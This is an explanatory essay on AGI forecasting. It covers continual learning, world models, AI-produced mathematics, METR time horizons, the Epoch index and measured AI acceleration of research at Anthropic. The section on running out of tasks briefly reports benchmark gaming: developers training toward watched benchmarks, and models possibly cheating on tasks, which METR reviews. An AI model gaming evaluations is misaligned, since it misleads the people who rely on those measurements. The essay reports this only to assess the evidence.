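Jerry Tworek, a former vice president of research at OpenAI who worked on its reasoning models, once believed that large-scale reinforcement learning was the last thing needed for AGI. In 2024 he thought AGI might arrive in 2025. By August 2026 he had changed his mind, according to the Chinese outlet 机器之心's *离开OpenAI和Google后，两位大模型核心负责人决定卷下一代架构* (2026).

In his explanation, laboratory researchers write training tasks for the abilities they want, then test the model on similar tasks, so scores rise for as long as training continues. Users bring vaguer problems, in combinations that nobody wrote a task for. When the model fails on these, the laboratory collects examples and trains it again. On this account, the model learns almost nothing on its own after release.

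Developers have two ways around this, and Tworek finds both inadequate. The first is to put new information into the context window. This is quick and leaves old skills intact, but the window fills up, and whatever the harness then deletes or compresses is lost. An assistant that takes in 20,000 words each working day would fill a million-token window, which holds about 750,000 words of English, in under eight weeks.

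The second is to keep training the model's parameters on new data. Gradient descent then adjusts the same parameters that store the older skills, and nothing in the new data penalizes losing those skills, so the model can lose them, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. This training also needs far more examples than a new employee would. 机器之心 adds that researchers have worked on both problems for years without finding a simple and reliable solution, which makes this route distant.

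Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, is more optimistic about the second method, though not about today's language models, which he thinks cover about a quarter of intelligence. In Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, he says forgetting is "totally curable" with the ideas behind an algorithm called continual backpropagation, which resets a few little-used units at a time. In *Loss of Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (2024), Dohare, Sutton and colleagues tested the algorithm by training image classifiers on thousands of small tasks in a row. Ordinary networks gradually lost the ability to learn, and in one case accuracy fell from 89% on an early task to 77% on the 2,000th. Networks that used continual backpropagation kept learning. However, the experiment tested whether networks could keep learning new things, which is different from remembering old ones,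 and it used networks far smaller than a leading language model.

There is also a case that good notes are enough. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reported that retaining the model's reasoning and summarizing long sessions tripled GPT-5.6's score without changing its parameters. With both settings on, GPT-5.6 finished all six levels of a game in which no leading model on the official leaderboard had passed the first. Frieder's agents also learn only through text. They write down confirmed rules, rejected hypotheses and reusable scripts, and read these files when an earlier context window is gone. The winners of ARC Prize's 2026 paper award gave a model a complete record of what it had seen and done and let it search that record with code.

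These results suggest that bad bookkeeping caused many failures that looked like an inability to learn. But each game covers only about ten minutes of human learning, since ARC Prize's human testers got through about nine in 90 minutes. An employee's judgment about which customers will complain or which part of the code is fragile builds up over months, and much of it never gets written down. None of the ARC results would change the zero that Hendrycks and colleagues gave GPT-5 for long-term memory storage.

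Tworek has founded a company, Core Automation, with Rohan Anil, who helped lead pretraining for Google's Gemini. They want to build learning into the network's architecture, so that a model updates itself from use without losing older skills. Tworek does not think this will take long. In an interview summarized by 许, in *前OpenAI研究副总裁：人类研究员的时间还剩2年*, he calls the architecture the bottleneck and guesses that human researchers will matter to AI research for only about two more years. He says agents are still poor at open-ended exploration, but they carry out clear instructions so well that an experiment that took a month might take a day. He therefore believes today's systems will soon help to find something essential that their own designs lack.

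### Models of the physical world

Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks and was Meta's chief AI scientist before he left to found AMI Labs. The company raised a reported $1 billion in its first funding round (Dina, 2026, *A toddler beats ChatGPT*). In April, LeCun told an audience at Brown University that AI systems manipulate language and "fool us into thinking they are smart" (Brown University, 2026, *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI*). In October, he said in Seoul that the next breakthrough will not come from larger language models (Jo, 2026, *Yann LeCun sees Korea edge in AI’s shift to physical world*).

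LeCun's argument rests on the difference between predicting text and predicting video. A language model chooses among a fixed list of tokens, so it can give every possible next token a probability. Code and mathematics suit this method because their sequences are fairly predictable. The next frame from a camera pointed at a street could be any of an astronomical number of images, and a network trained to predict every pixel tends to average them into a blur. IT之家's *“AI教父”杨立昆：下一代AI须理解现实世界* (2026) reports that LeCun told an audience in Seoul that any teenager can learn to drive with a few hours' practice, while no company has built a car that drives itself everywhere.

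LeCun also argues from the amount of data a child takes in. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and he estimates that the optic nerves carry around two million bytes a second. That comes to about 10¹⁴ bytes, roughly as much as all the text used to train a large language model. The comparison is weaker evidence than it seems, because most of what the eye takes in repeats what it took in a moment earlier, and people who are blind from birth grow up with normal intelligence.

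AMI Labs is developing what LeCun calls world models, using a design called the Joint Embedding Predictive Architecture, or JEPA (Nam, 2026, *AI pioneer sees Korea's role in developing world model*). One part of the network turns each video frame into a list of numbers that summarizes it. Another part takes the current summary and a proposed action and predicts the summary of what comes next, so it doesn't have to predict details such as the movement of leaves. To plan, a robot uses the model to predict the results of many possible actions, then performs the one whose predicted result is closest to its goal.

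The natural test is to have a robot do something it has not practiced. In *V-JEPA 2* (2025), Assran, Bardes and colleagues at Meta trained a model on more than a million hours of video and then on 62 hours of robot recordings, and used it to control robot arms in two laboratories that the recordings did not cover. The arms picked up and placed unfamiliar objects in 65–80% of attempts. The newest success rate from LeCun's circle is similar, at 70%. It comes from research that Quentin Garrido of AMI Labs cited in October when he proposed pairing a world model with a second network that chooses movements quickly (김 (2026), in *얀 르쿤의 AMI랩스, 로봇에 '미래 예측 능력' 심는다*). At that rate, a chore made up of five such tasks would succeed only 17% of the time if a single failure ruined it. Robots are therefore still far from reliable, and these rates are not evidence that JEPA will make them reliable sooner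 than its rivals will.

LeCun and Randall Balestriero published more direct evidence for their approach on October 29. They report that a small model trained on good data forms a better picture of the world than a language model 660 times larger (Cadot (2026), in *Yann LeCun tient peut-être la preuve que la taille d'un LLM*). If that holds up, size is a poor substitute for the right kind of training, at least for this purpose. Building a model with a better picture of the world is still some way from building a robot that can clear a table.

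Results on the ARC-AGI-3 games are evidence against the stronger version of LeCun's claim, that language models cannot predict the consequences of actions. In a May review, ARC Prize found that GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 often identified what one action did but misinterpreted the game as a whole. By September, Astra was writing down each game's objects and rules in its own compact notation and using them to plan. When researchers let it run code, it built simulators and checked their predictions against what happened. Astra had built a world model in text, but a game with fixed rules on a small grid is far easier to describe that way than a kitchen, so the result does not weaken LeCun's point about robots.

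Clumsy robots would delay AGI only under definitions that include physical work. The survey milestones include it, but the Forecasting Research Institute's test does not. LeCun would say that office work also requires an understanding of cause and effect that models don't learn from text. That claim is more doubtful than it was a year ago, since programmers now give so much of their work to models trained mostly on text.

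### Original ideas

The last claim is that models can only recombine what people have already written. LeCun made a version of it in Seoul, saying that AI replays humanity's accumulated knowledge, except in mathematics and software development (박 (2026), in *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*). Few critics would have made that exception a few years ago.

Mathematics is a good place to test the claim, because nobody can copy the proof of an open problem. Four results from the autumn of 2026 matter most:

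- **Navier–Stokes.** In September OpenAI published a proof that the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force. Some 10,000 agents found it in 88 hours, Live Science reports in *"Why would you ruin your career?"* (2026). In November the mathematicians Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge released a heavily AI-assisted proof that needs no outside force.
- **The 722 manuscripts.** In October OpenAI posted papers with solutions or progress on 372 problems. Mowshowitz, in *New Math from OpenAI* (2026), says that the company had given its model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each.
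- **The Exponential Time Hypothesis.** 3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether some assignment of true and false to a list of variables satisfies a set of short logical conditions. The hypothesis held that the time needed must grow exponentially with the number of variables. OpenAI's AI refuted it with a machine-checked proof, as Fortnow explains in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). Anthropic reports that one of its own models found the core of another refutation with no human input.
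- **The Riemann hypothesis.** Alpöge, working with Claude, produced a proof of this conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, which had been open since 1859. Faisal lists it among the year's results.

Together, these results refute the claim that current designs cannot produce important new knowledge. The result on the Exponential Time Hypothesis is perhaps the clearest example. Computer scientists had built a large body of theory by assuming the hypothesis was true, so a model that only reproduced its training text would have assumed it too. Most forecasters had expected such results later, if at all.

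It is less clear how much of the originality belonged to the AI in each case. Buckmaster says that OpenAI took up the method for its Navier–Stokes proof after hearing of his unpublished work with Alpöge, and OpenAI denies having seen that work. Alpöge worked with Claude on the Riemann hypothesis, so that proof is better evidence of what a mathematician and a model can do together than of what a model can do alone. People also chose the problems. According to Faisal, ARC Prize believes that AI can now work exhaustively through open problems once somebody has formalized them, and that the remaining "invention gap" is creating new ideas. ARC-AGI-4, due in early 2027, is meant to measure that gap.

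Mathematics also has an advantage over most work because a program such as Lean can mechanically check each step of a fully written-out proof. If a model has a one in 1,000 chance of proving a theorem on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, then 10,000 attempts give it a better than 99.99% chance of at least one correct proof, which the checker will find. Without a checker, about ten correct proofs would be hidden among 9,990 wrong ones. Real attempts are far from independent, but the example shows how automatic checking can turn rare successes into a dependable result.

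OpenAI's manuscripts show that errors can get through where the check is missing. Only about 45% of them came with computer-checkable code, according to the Xena Project, a group that promotes formal proof. Retraction Watch reports that OpenAI withdrew three papers the day after posting them because of a sign error. A mathematician can at least find a sign error by reading, but it may take years to learn whether a business strategy or a theory of history is right, and we may never find out. AI research falls in between, since experiments can test an idea but take time and compute. Models have so far done poorly when asked to invent a training method as good as a recent human one.

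Original work in mathematics is therefore no longer a missing ability. AI still lacks the ability to choose which questions are worth asking and to do original work in fields where answers are hard to check.

### A proof that learning human-like thought is intractable

The arguments so far rest on evidence, and new systems have made several of them outdated. *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (2024), by van Rooij, Guest and colleagues, instead attempts to prove mathematically that learning from data cannot produce human-like intelligence in any practical amount of time. If the proof succeeds, no new system could make it outdated. It assumes an engineer who has perfect data and can use any learning method.

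1. Human behavior is a probability distribution over pairs of situations and responses. The engineer can draw samples from it.
2. She succeeds if she finds a program, below some fixed length, that gives a human-like response to new situations noticeably more often than guessing would. This is a very low bar.
3. A practical method must finish in polynomial time, meaning that the time it takes grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem. The method may make random choices.
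4. Now take a different problem. Somebody supplies samples and promises that either a short program fits them perfectly or no short program does noticeably better than chance. The task is to say which. Building on a theorem by Shuichi Hirahara, the paper shows that this problem is NP-hard, so a fast method for it would give a fast method for 3-SAT and thousands of other problems.
5. The engineer's method would solve it. She runs the method on the samples and tests the resulting program on new ones. If the program beats chance, a perfect program exists, and if it doesn't, none does.
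6. Her method would then give a fast randomized algorithm for every problem in the class NP. Almost no computer scientist believes that such an algorithm exists, so neither does her method.

The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis does not affect this argument. It shows that 3-SAT can be solved in less than exponential time, but the argument's proof assumes only that NP-hard problems have no polynomial-time algorithm, which is still an open question.

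Michael Guerzhoy's *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that Achieving AGI Using Machine Learning is Intractable* (2024) identifies the proof's weak point. The samples in step 4 can come from any distribution, including one built to hide a pattern, whereas the samples in step 1 come from people. The theorem shows that no method succeeds on *every* distribution, but an engineer only needs a method that succeeds on one. Similarly, 3-SAT software routinely solves industrial problems with a million variables, although no known method is fast on every 3-SAT problem.

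For the same reason, the argument proves too much. None of its six steps uses a fact about human beings, so if "situations and responses" were replaced with "photographs and labels", they would show that no practical method can learn to label photographs better than chance, which networks have done for well over a decade.

Van Rooij and colleagues could reply that nobody has shown human behavior to be one of the easy distributions. That is true, but it leaves their conclusion a conjecture. According to Guerzhoy, a repaired proof would have to define "human-like" precisely enough to show that this particular distribution is hard, and account for the built-in biases of real learning systems, which make some patterns much easier to learn than others.

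## Trends in measured capabilities

A forecaster can also measure how fast AI is improving without deciding which abilities it lacks. If some measure of ability has risen steadily for years, and she knows what value AGI would need, she can extend the trend to estimate when AI will reach that value. Most forecasts of this kind rely on METR's time horizon or on the Epoch Capabilities Index.

### How METR measures a time horizon

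Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced the time horizon in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*. They collected 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, all of which a program could score. The shortest took a person a few seconds, such as picking out the shell script from four file names. One task of about an hour was to work out from examples how to convert data from one format to another, and write a program to do it. One eight-hour task was to achieve a 30-fold speedup in a program that replays past financial trades.

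Professionals with an average of about five years' experience then made timed attempts at most of the tasks. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times taken by the people who succeeded. The researchers estimated the length of 21 tasks for which they had no usable human time. Each AI model attempted each task about eight times, and each attempt counted as a pass or a fail.

For each model, Kwa and colleagues fitted a logistic curve, which falls from nearly 100% success on short tasks to nearly zero on long ones:

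p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here p is the chance of success and t is the time the task takes a person. Fitting the formula to the model's results gives h and β. When t equals h, the chance of success is 50%, so h is the 50% time horizon. β sets how steeply the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. Because the formula depends on the ratio of t to h, going from one hour to two counts the same as going from ten to twenty.

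Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in the paper, had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of about 15 minutes. These imply a β of about 1. At that value, the curve gives the model a 20% chance of completing a four-hour task.

A time horizon measures how hard a task is, not how long an AI takes to do it, and an AI usually finishes several times faster than a person would. The task has to be one coherent piece of work. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* counts a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because many people could divide the problems among themselves.

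The human times come from people new to the project. Kwa and colleagues also used five real problems from METR's own code, and outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long to fix them as the staff who maintained the code. The AI models' results fitted the contractors' times. If those ratios are typical, an insider could do an eight-hour task on METR's scale in between half an hour and an hour and a half.

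### How fast the horizon has grown

From 2019 to early 2025, the 50% horizon of the best models doubled every 212 days, or about seven months, with a 95% range of 171 to 249 days. The 80% horizon was about one-fifth as long and doubled at the same pace. Among models released in 2024, the doubling time was about three months, but there were too few of them to show whether the trend had changed.

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) provided better evidence, with 228 tasks, including 31 that would take a person eight hours or more, up from 14. The doubling time since 2019 stayed at 196 days, but it was 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. Some of this speed came from the choice of tasks, since the older version had given 165 days for the period since 2023. GPT-4 did worse on the new tasks and GPT-5 did better, which made the trend between them steeper.

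| Model | Released | 50% time horizon | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 0.5 to 1.8 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra | Second half of 2026 | About a working week | Not reported |

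The figure for Opus 4.6 comes from *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026). Cotra works at METR, and in January she had expected the horizon to reach 24 hours by the end of the year. The rows for earlier models predate a correction in March that lowered recent horizons by up to 20%.

In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published METR's next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, which used much longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports, citing The Information, that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take people about a working week and that the horizon is doubling every 3.6 months. The fast trend has therefore lasted for more than two years. The one-week estimate should have a wide error range, since the range for Opus 4.6 already ran from less than one working day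 to more than eight.

The doubling time is much more certain than any single horizon. Kwa and colleagues explain that a set of tasks that happens to be easy for AI raises every model's horizon together, so the slope of the trend line doesn't change. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalyzed the data to allow for uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, while a systematic error in the human times could change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time could still be wrong if METR gave its harder tasks to more skilled people, because the lengths of those tasks would then be too short compared with the rest. This possible bias has not been tested.

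### From 16 hours to a working month

In May 2026 METR warned that its time-horizon measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. A working month is about 167 hours, or 10.4 times as long, so the horizon would have to double about 3.4 times to grow from 16 hours to a working month. That would take about two years if it doubled every seven months, and about one year if it doubled every three and a half.

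Starting from a 40-hour week in autumn 2026, reaching a month would take another 2.1 doublings, or seven to eight months at the newest rate. In early 2025, Kwa and colleagues extended the trend of doubling every seven months and projected the same milestone for between late 2028 and early 2031.

The doubling time matters far more to this calculation than the starting point. If every measured horizon is twice as long as it should be, the milestone arrives one doubling later, which is a matter of months, whereas a doubling time twice as long as assumed doubles the whole wait. Errors in the starting point can still matter. At the fast rate, a month-long horizon is 17 months away if Opus 4.6 is at the bottom of its range, and less than five months away if it is at the top.

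A company that needs AI to succeed 80% of the time will wait longer for it to handle month-long tasks. METR's curve put the 80% horizon of Opus 4.6 at a little over an hour. Reaching a month would take about seven more doublings, or two years at the fast rate. The estimate of the current horizon may be too low, because other reasonable curves would double it.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

METR's tasks cover a narrow range of work. The Epoch Capabilities Index covers a wider range, but models have mostly been evaluated on different tests, so averaging their scores would favor models evaluated on easier tests.

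Epoch AI compares models that took different tests using item response theory, which exam boards use to compare pupils who sat different papers. Each model has an ability θ, and each test has a difficulty b and a slope a, which measures how sharply it separates weak models from strong ones. The predicted score is σ(a(θ − b)), where σ is the S-shaped logistic function. A program searches for the abilities, difficulties and slopes that best reproduce all the recorded scores.

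Suppose an easy test and a hard test both have a slope of 1. The oldest of three models scores 50% on the easy test, the middle one scores 90% on the easy test and 20% on the hard one, and the newest scores 50% on the hard test. The middle model is 2.2 units above the easy test's difficulty and 1.4 units below the hard test's, so the tests are 3.6 units apart. A score of 50% puts a model at the test's difficulty, so the newest model must be 3.6 units above the oldest, although they took no test in common.

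The last step rescales the results so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. In November 2026, Epoch AI reported in its newsletter, *The Epoch Brief*, that Claude Fable 5.2 had set a record of 174, five points above GPT-6 Astra. GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied it a week later. The best score rose by 24 points in the 15 months from GPT-5 in August 2025 to Fable 5.2, or about 19 points a year. That is faster than the 14 points a year since September 2024, but a rate based on two record-setting models is only a weak sign of further acceleration.

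### Whether progress has accelerated

An apparent acceleration in AI capabilities may reflect only a few lucky data points. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested for this in April by comparing eight curves on four measures of ability. The measures were the index itself, the logarithm of METR's 50% horizon, an index built from several mathematics benchmarks, and one built from WeirdML, a set of unusual machine learning problems.

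The simplest curve was a straight line, meaning no acceleration. Another was a line that could bend at whatever date fitted best. A third used separate lines for reasoning models and all other models. The remaining five curved upward, from a gentle logarithmic bend to a hyperbola, which reaches infinity on a definite date.

A flexible curve can nearly always fit past data better than a straight line, so Epoch AI judged the curves by how well they predicted data left out of the fit. For its own index, it first fitted each curve to the scores of models released up to June 2024, then compared the predictions with the scores of models from the following six months. It added the next model to the fitted data and repeated this until the data ran out. It considered the curve with the smallest average error the best.

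The pair of lines was the best predictor overall, with reasoning models starting from a higher level and then improving two to three times as fast as other models. The single straight line predicted better on only one of the four measures, WeirdML. Models have only five attempts to submit working code on WeirdML and cannot use tools, unlike the conditions developers train for. The result could also be a false negative, since Epoch AI had only about a year of WeirdML scores from before reasoning models.

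The test is strong evidence that progress sped up in 2024. It doesn't show what shape the acceleration took, because several of the upward curves were nearly as accurate as the two lines at predicting six months ahead. Extended over five years, those curves lead to very different dates. If the two lines are right, progress changed speed once and has been steady since. *METR time horizons now 10x/year*, a forum post from early 2026, predicts that horizon growth will slow again in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizable share of computing budgets. METR's figures for November show no sign of this yet.

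### Tidy tasks and messy work

The most serious doubt about these trends is whether they apply to work that nobody can score automatically. Kwa and colleagues rated their longer tasks on 16 kinds of "messiness", such as unclear feedback, limited resources and real-time coordination with others. The average task had 3.2 of these and none had more than 8. They thought that writing a good research paper would have between 9 and 15. Each additional kind lowered the success rate by about eight percentage points, after allowing for task length.

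METR replies that models succeed less often on messier tasks but show a similar trend of improvement. On tasks of under an hour, success rose by about 40 percentage points over roughly two years in both the tidier and the messier half. METR has also found that time horizons grow exponentially in other fields, although they can be many times longer or shorter there. This is reasonable evidence against a plateau just beyond the tidiest tasks, but it provides little evidence about work as messy as a research paper, because the suite had nothing like it.

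The November update began to fill that gap. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its own researchers considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Still, METR rated the latest models' test designs "borderline above the bar", up from clearly below it a year earlier.

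Epoch AI found a similar gap with its own work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) reports that none of six models, including the two at the top of Epoch's index, met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, converted models' scores on the Epoch index into time horizons and compared them with horizons that OpenAI and Google had measured on their own employees' tasks. At 80% success, the converted horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. The conversion is only an estimate, and some of the company tasks may be impossible for anyone, which would make the real-world horizons look too short.

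If the gap stays constant at a factor of 33, or about five doublings, real work will lag the benchmark by about a year and a half at the fast rate or three years at the slow one. That would weaken the case for short timelines less than the size of the gap suggests. But Naam also found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the benchmark trend would predict. If that continues, the lag will grow every year, and the benchmark's doubling time will be too short for forecasting real work. Four months of data from one company are not enough to establish whether the gap is constant or growing, which is the most important question for anyone extrapolating the trend.

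### Running out of tasks, and aiming at the test

A test stops being informative once models pass nearly all of it. To measure a 50% horizon of 40 hours, METR needs many tasks of about that length, including some that the model fails. In version 1.1 of its task suite, no task was longer than about 30 hours, and METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more. Its researchers guessed how long the others would take, and such guesses are often wrong by a factor of two or three.

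When most test tasks are shorter than a model's time horizon, small analytical choices can have unexpected effects on the estimated horizon. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that treating Opus 4.6 as having passed every task shorter than 15 minutes lowered its 50% horizon from 12 hours to 9, even though the hypothetical results were better than the real ones. Without failures on easy tasks, the fitted curve became steeper and crossed 50% at a shorter task length.

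METR responded to saturation by adding longer tasks, which is expensive. Having three engineers each spend a working month on one task would cost about $72,000 at the hourly rate Kwa and colleagues assumed for a Google engineer, and the method needs dozens of such tasks. Epoch AI can extend its index more easily, because it can add a new, harder benchmark as soon as a few models have taken both that benchmark and some older ones.

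Developers also choose what to train for, and they know which benchmarks people watch. *How to game the METR plot* argues that so few tasks determine a leading model's horizon that training on the same topics could raise it noticeably. METR itself found that leaving out the 15% of tasks that are public cut the horizon of Opus 4.6 from 12 hours to about seven, almost entirely because the model had done so well on a handful of machine learning research problems.

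Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and METR thinks the scores are genuine because the model is good at similar problems elsewhere. METR also keeps most of its tasks private and has people review runs in which a model may have cheated. These precautions prevent memorization, but a company can still train a model on tasks of the same general kind. If that training produces a real skill, it is fair to count it, but forecasters may wrongly assume that skills developers did not train for have improved at the same rate. Epoch AI acknowledges that its acceleration test has this limitation, since the three measures that sped up are concentrated in mathematics and programming, where developers have put the most effort.

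### What value would count as AGI

Extrapolating a trend in scores gives a date for AGI only if the forecaster knows what score would correspond to AGI. The Epoch index is little help in choosing that score, because its points have no meaning outside the index. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that benchmark scores can show that one model is better than another but not by how much. If so, equal gains in score may reflect unequal gains in real ability, and a steady rise of 14 points a year could hide an acceleration or a slowdown in ability.

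Time horizons use a familiar unit, but their scale is also uneven. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, estimated how hard tasks of each length are for AI and found almost no difference in difficulty between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks. Going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. This makes the progress of 2023 and 2024 look less impressive. It cannot explain the fast progress of 2025, when the horizon grew from one hour to five, doubling about every four months, because the scale is close to even in that range.

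An AI that can do every task an expert can do, however long, has an infinite horizon by definition. Kwa and colleagues infer that if AGI ever arrives, the trend must first become faster than exponential. A forecaster who extends an ordinary exponential has to choose a finite horizon as the threshold instead. Raising that threshold from one month to ten working years, or 20,000 hours, adds 6.9 doublings, which take two more years at the fast rate and four at the slow one. In such an extrapolation, even a huge disagreement about the threshold changes the forecast by only a few years.

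A model with a long horizon on METR's tasks may still lack other abilities AGI needs. Kwa and colleagues chose a horizon of one month partly because new employees take about that long to become useful, so an AI that could work for a month might learn a job as they do. But METR designs its tasks to need as little background knowledge as possible and starts each attempt afresh, so a model could reach a one-month horizon on them and still be unable to learn on the job.

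## Measurements of how far AI speeds up AI research

Extending a trend assumes that whatever drove it will keep working at the same pace. Research drives much of AI's progress, and AI now does part of that research. If AI contributes more each year, forecasts based on past trends will give dates that are too late.

Suppose AGI is four years away at the 2024–2025 pace of progress. If AI doubles that pace and it then holds steady, AGI arrives in two years. If the pace doubles again after the first year, AGI arrives in a year and a half, because the first year covers half the distance and the next six months cover the rest. A forecaster who fits her trend only to the newest models has already counted the first doubling, so her error depends on how much further the pace rises.

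Estimates of AI's effect so far run from a 19% slowdown to a twelvefold speed-up, largely because they measure different things.

### Faster workers and faster progress

A researcher can work much faster without the company's models improving much faster. Suppose an experiment takes ten days. The researcher spends four of them planning it, writing the code and reading the results, and waits six days for the computers. If AI makes her part four times as fast, it takes one day and the whole experiment takes seven, which is only 1.4 times as fast. Even if AI did her part instantly, the experiment would still take six days, or 1.7 times as fast. She could start other experiments while she waits, but those need compute too.

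This example leaves out that a researcher with more time can also choose better experiments and catch mistakes before they waste compute. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, uses a simple economic model that allows for this. In the model, labor and compute for experiments matter equally to the discovery of better algorithms, which get more ability out of the same training compute. If AI multiplies researchers' labor by L and their compute doesn't change, discoveries come √L times as fast.

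Better algorithms are only one source of progress, since developers also train with more compute each year. If algorithms supplied a share s of past progress, the overall speed-up is:

(1 − s) + s × √L

Cotra estimates that algorithms would have to improve 2.5 to 3 times as fast to double the overall pace of progress. This implies that algorithms account for between half and two thirds of current progress.

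| Labor speed-up (L) | Speed-up in finding algorithms (√L) | Speed-up in overall progress |
|---|---|---|
| 1.6 | 1.3 | 1.1 to 1.2 |
| 4 | 2 | 1.5 to 1.7 |
| 9 | 3 | 2.0 to 2.3 |
| 12 | 3.5 | 2.2 to 2.6 |

AI also has to help more over time to keep progress at twice the old pace, because faster research uses up the easy discoveries sooner and each later one takes more work. Cotra roughly estimates that after several months of doubled progress, researchers would need to be about ten times as productive. She compares this to each researcher living through ten days for every day that passes outside. Having ten times as many researchers would not be the same, because they would get in one another's way.

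### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The most direct measurement of progress inside a company is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on November 5. METR's evaluators spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, from August 12 to October 29, and their combined hours roughly equaled those of two and a half full-time employees, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They interviewed employees about 15 times and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models, which METR used mostly to analyze the data.

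METR did not try the unreleased models itself, but *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) explains that it got their benchmark scores and the dates when most employees could start using them. Outsiders who know only public release dates may see a model months after it began helping to build the next one.

METR measured Anthropic's progress on the company's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Scores rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as they did from March 2024 to October 2025, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

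The interval understates the uncertainty in the result because it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. When METR changed its assumptions, for example about how the difficulty of benchmark tasks is distributed, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9. Most of these alternatives fitted the data about equally well, so the index alone cannot rule out that progress barely accelerated. Anthropic's benchmarks are also getting too easy for its models.

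The unreleased models make the acceleration more believable. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the public models alone could show a single jump when Mythos arrived and otherwise steady progress. Newer internal models continued the faster trend and raised the estimate from about 1.7 to about 1.9.

Whether the acceleration extends beyond Anthropic is less clear. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make the later rise look too steep, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. Todd had suggested in the spring that Anthropic was behind on the index and might just have caught up. Catching up is easier than moving the frontier because a company that is behind can aim for results it knows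 are possible.

Based on the index and other evidence, most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before. They would not be surprised if the actual figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

METR subjectively estimated that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026, though Anthropic's staff had no consensus on the figure. If it is right, AI alone contributed a speed-up of about 1.7 times on the main estimate (1 plus 80% of the extra 0.9), or about 1.3 times on the estimate for all developers. METR confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute as a cause, but thought that causes other than AI probably played a large part in late 2025. One researcher named hiring as probably the biggest factor.

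Outsiders cannot properly check that judgment because Anthropic, which had the right to remove non-public information, redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could not discuss, among other things, estimates of algorithmic progress, intermediate measures, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. The analysis of bottlenecks would have helped show whether researchers face a hard limit, as in the ten-day experiment, or the looser one in Cotra's model. However, METR said that much of the redacted evidence had more than one plausible interpretation, so publishing it might not have settled the matter.

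There are a few smaller reasons for caution. Partway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides compute between safety and capabilities work. One METR team member had received and declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work. METR also acknowledges that it could lose access to companies if it criticizes redactions.

Anthropic's own figures had been close to METR's. In August the company said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, but "not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa reports that the central estimate in the private version of the same document was just under two, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of Anthropic's main indicators. Anthropic's safety policy treats a doubling caused by AI as a threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, thinks the company has already crossed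 it. Anthropic said in its filing to go public that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

### Google DeepMind's two statements

Google DeepMind found no significant speed-up in its own progress, Decrypt reported in *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (October 2026). AI wrote most of the company's production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. The company's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which Google DeepMind attributed to more compute and organizational investment.

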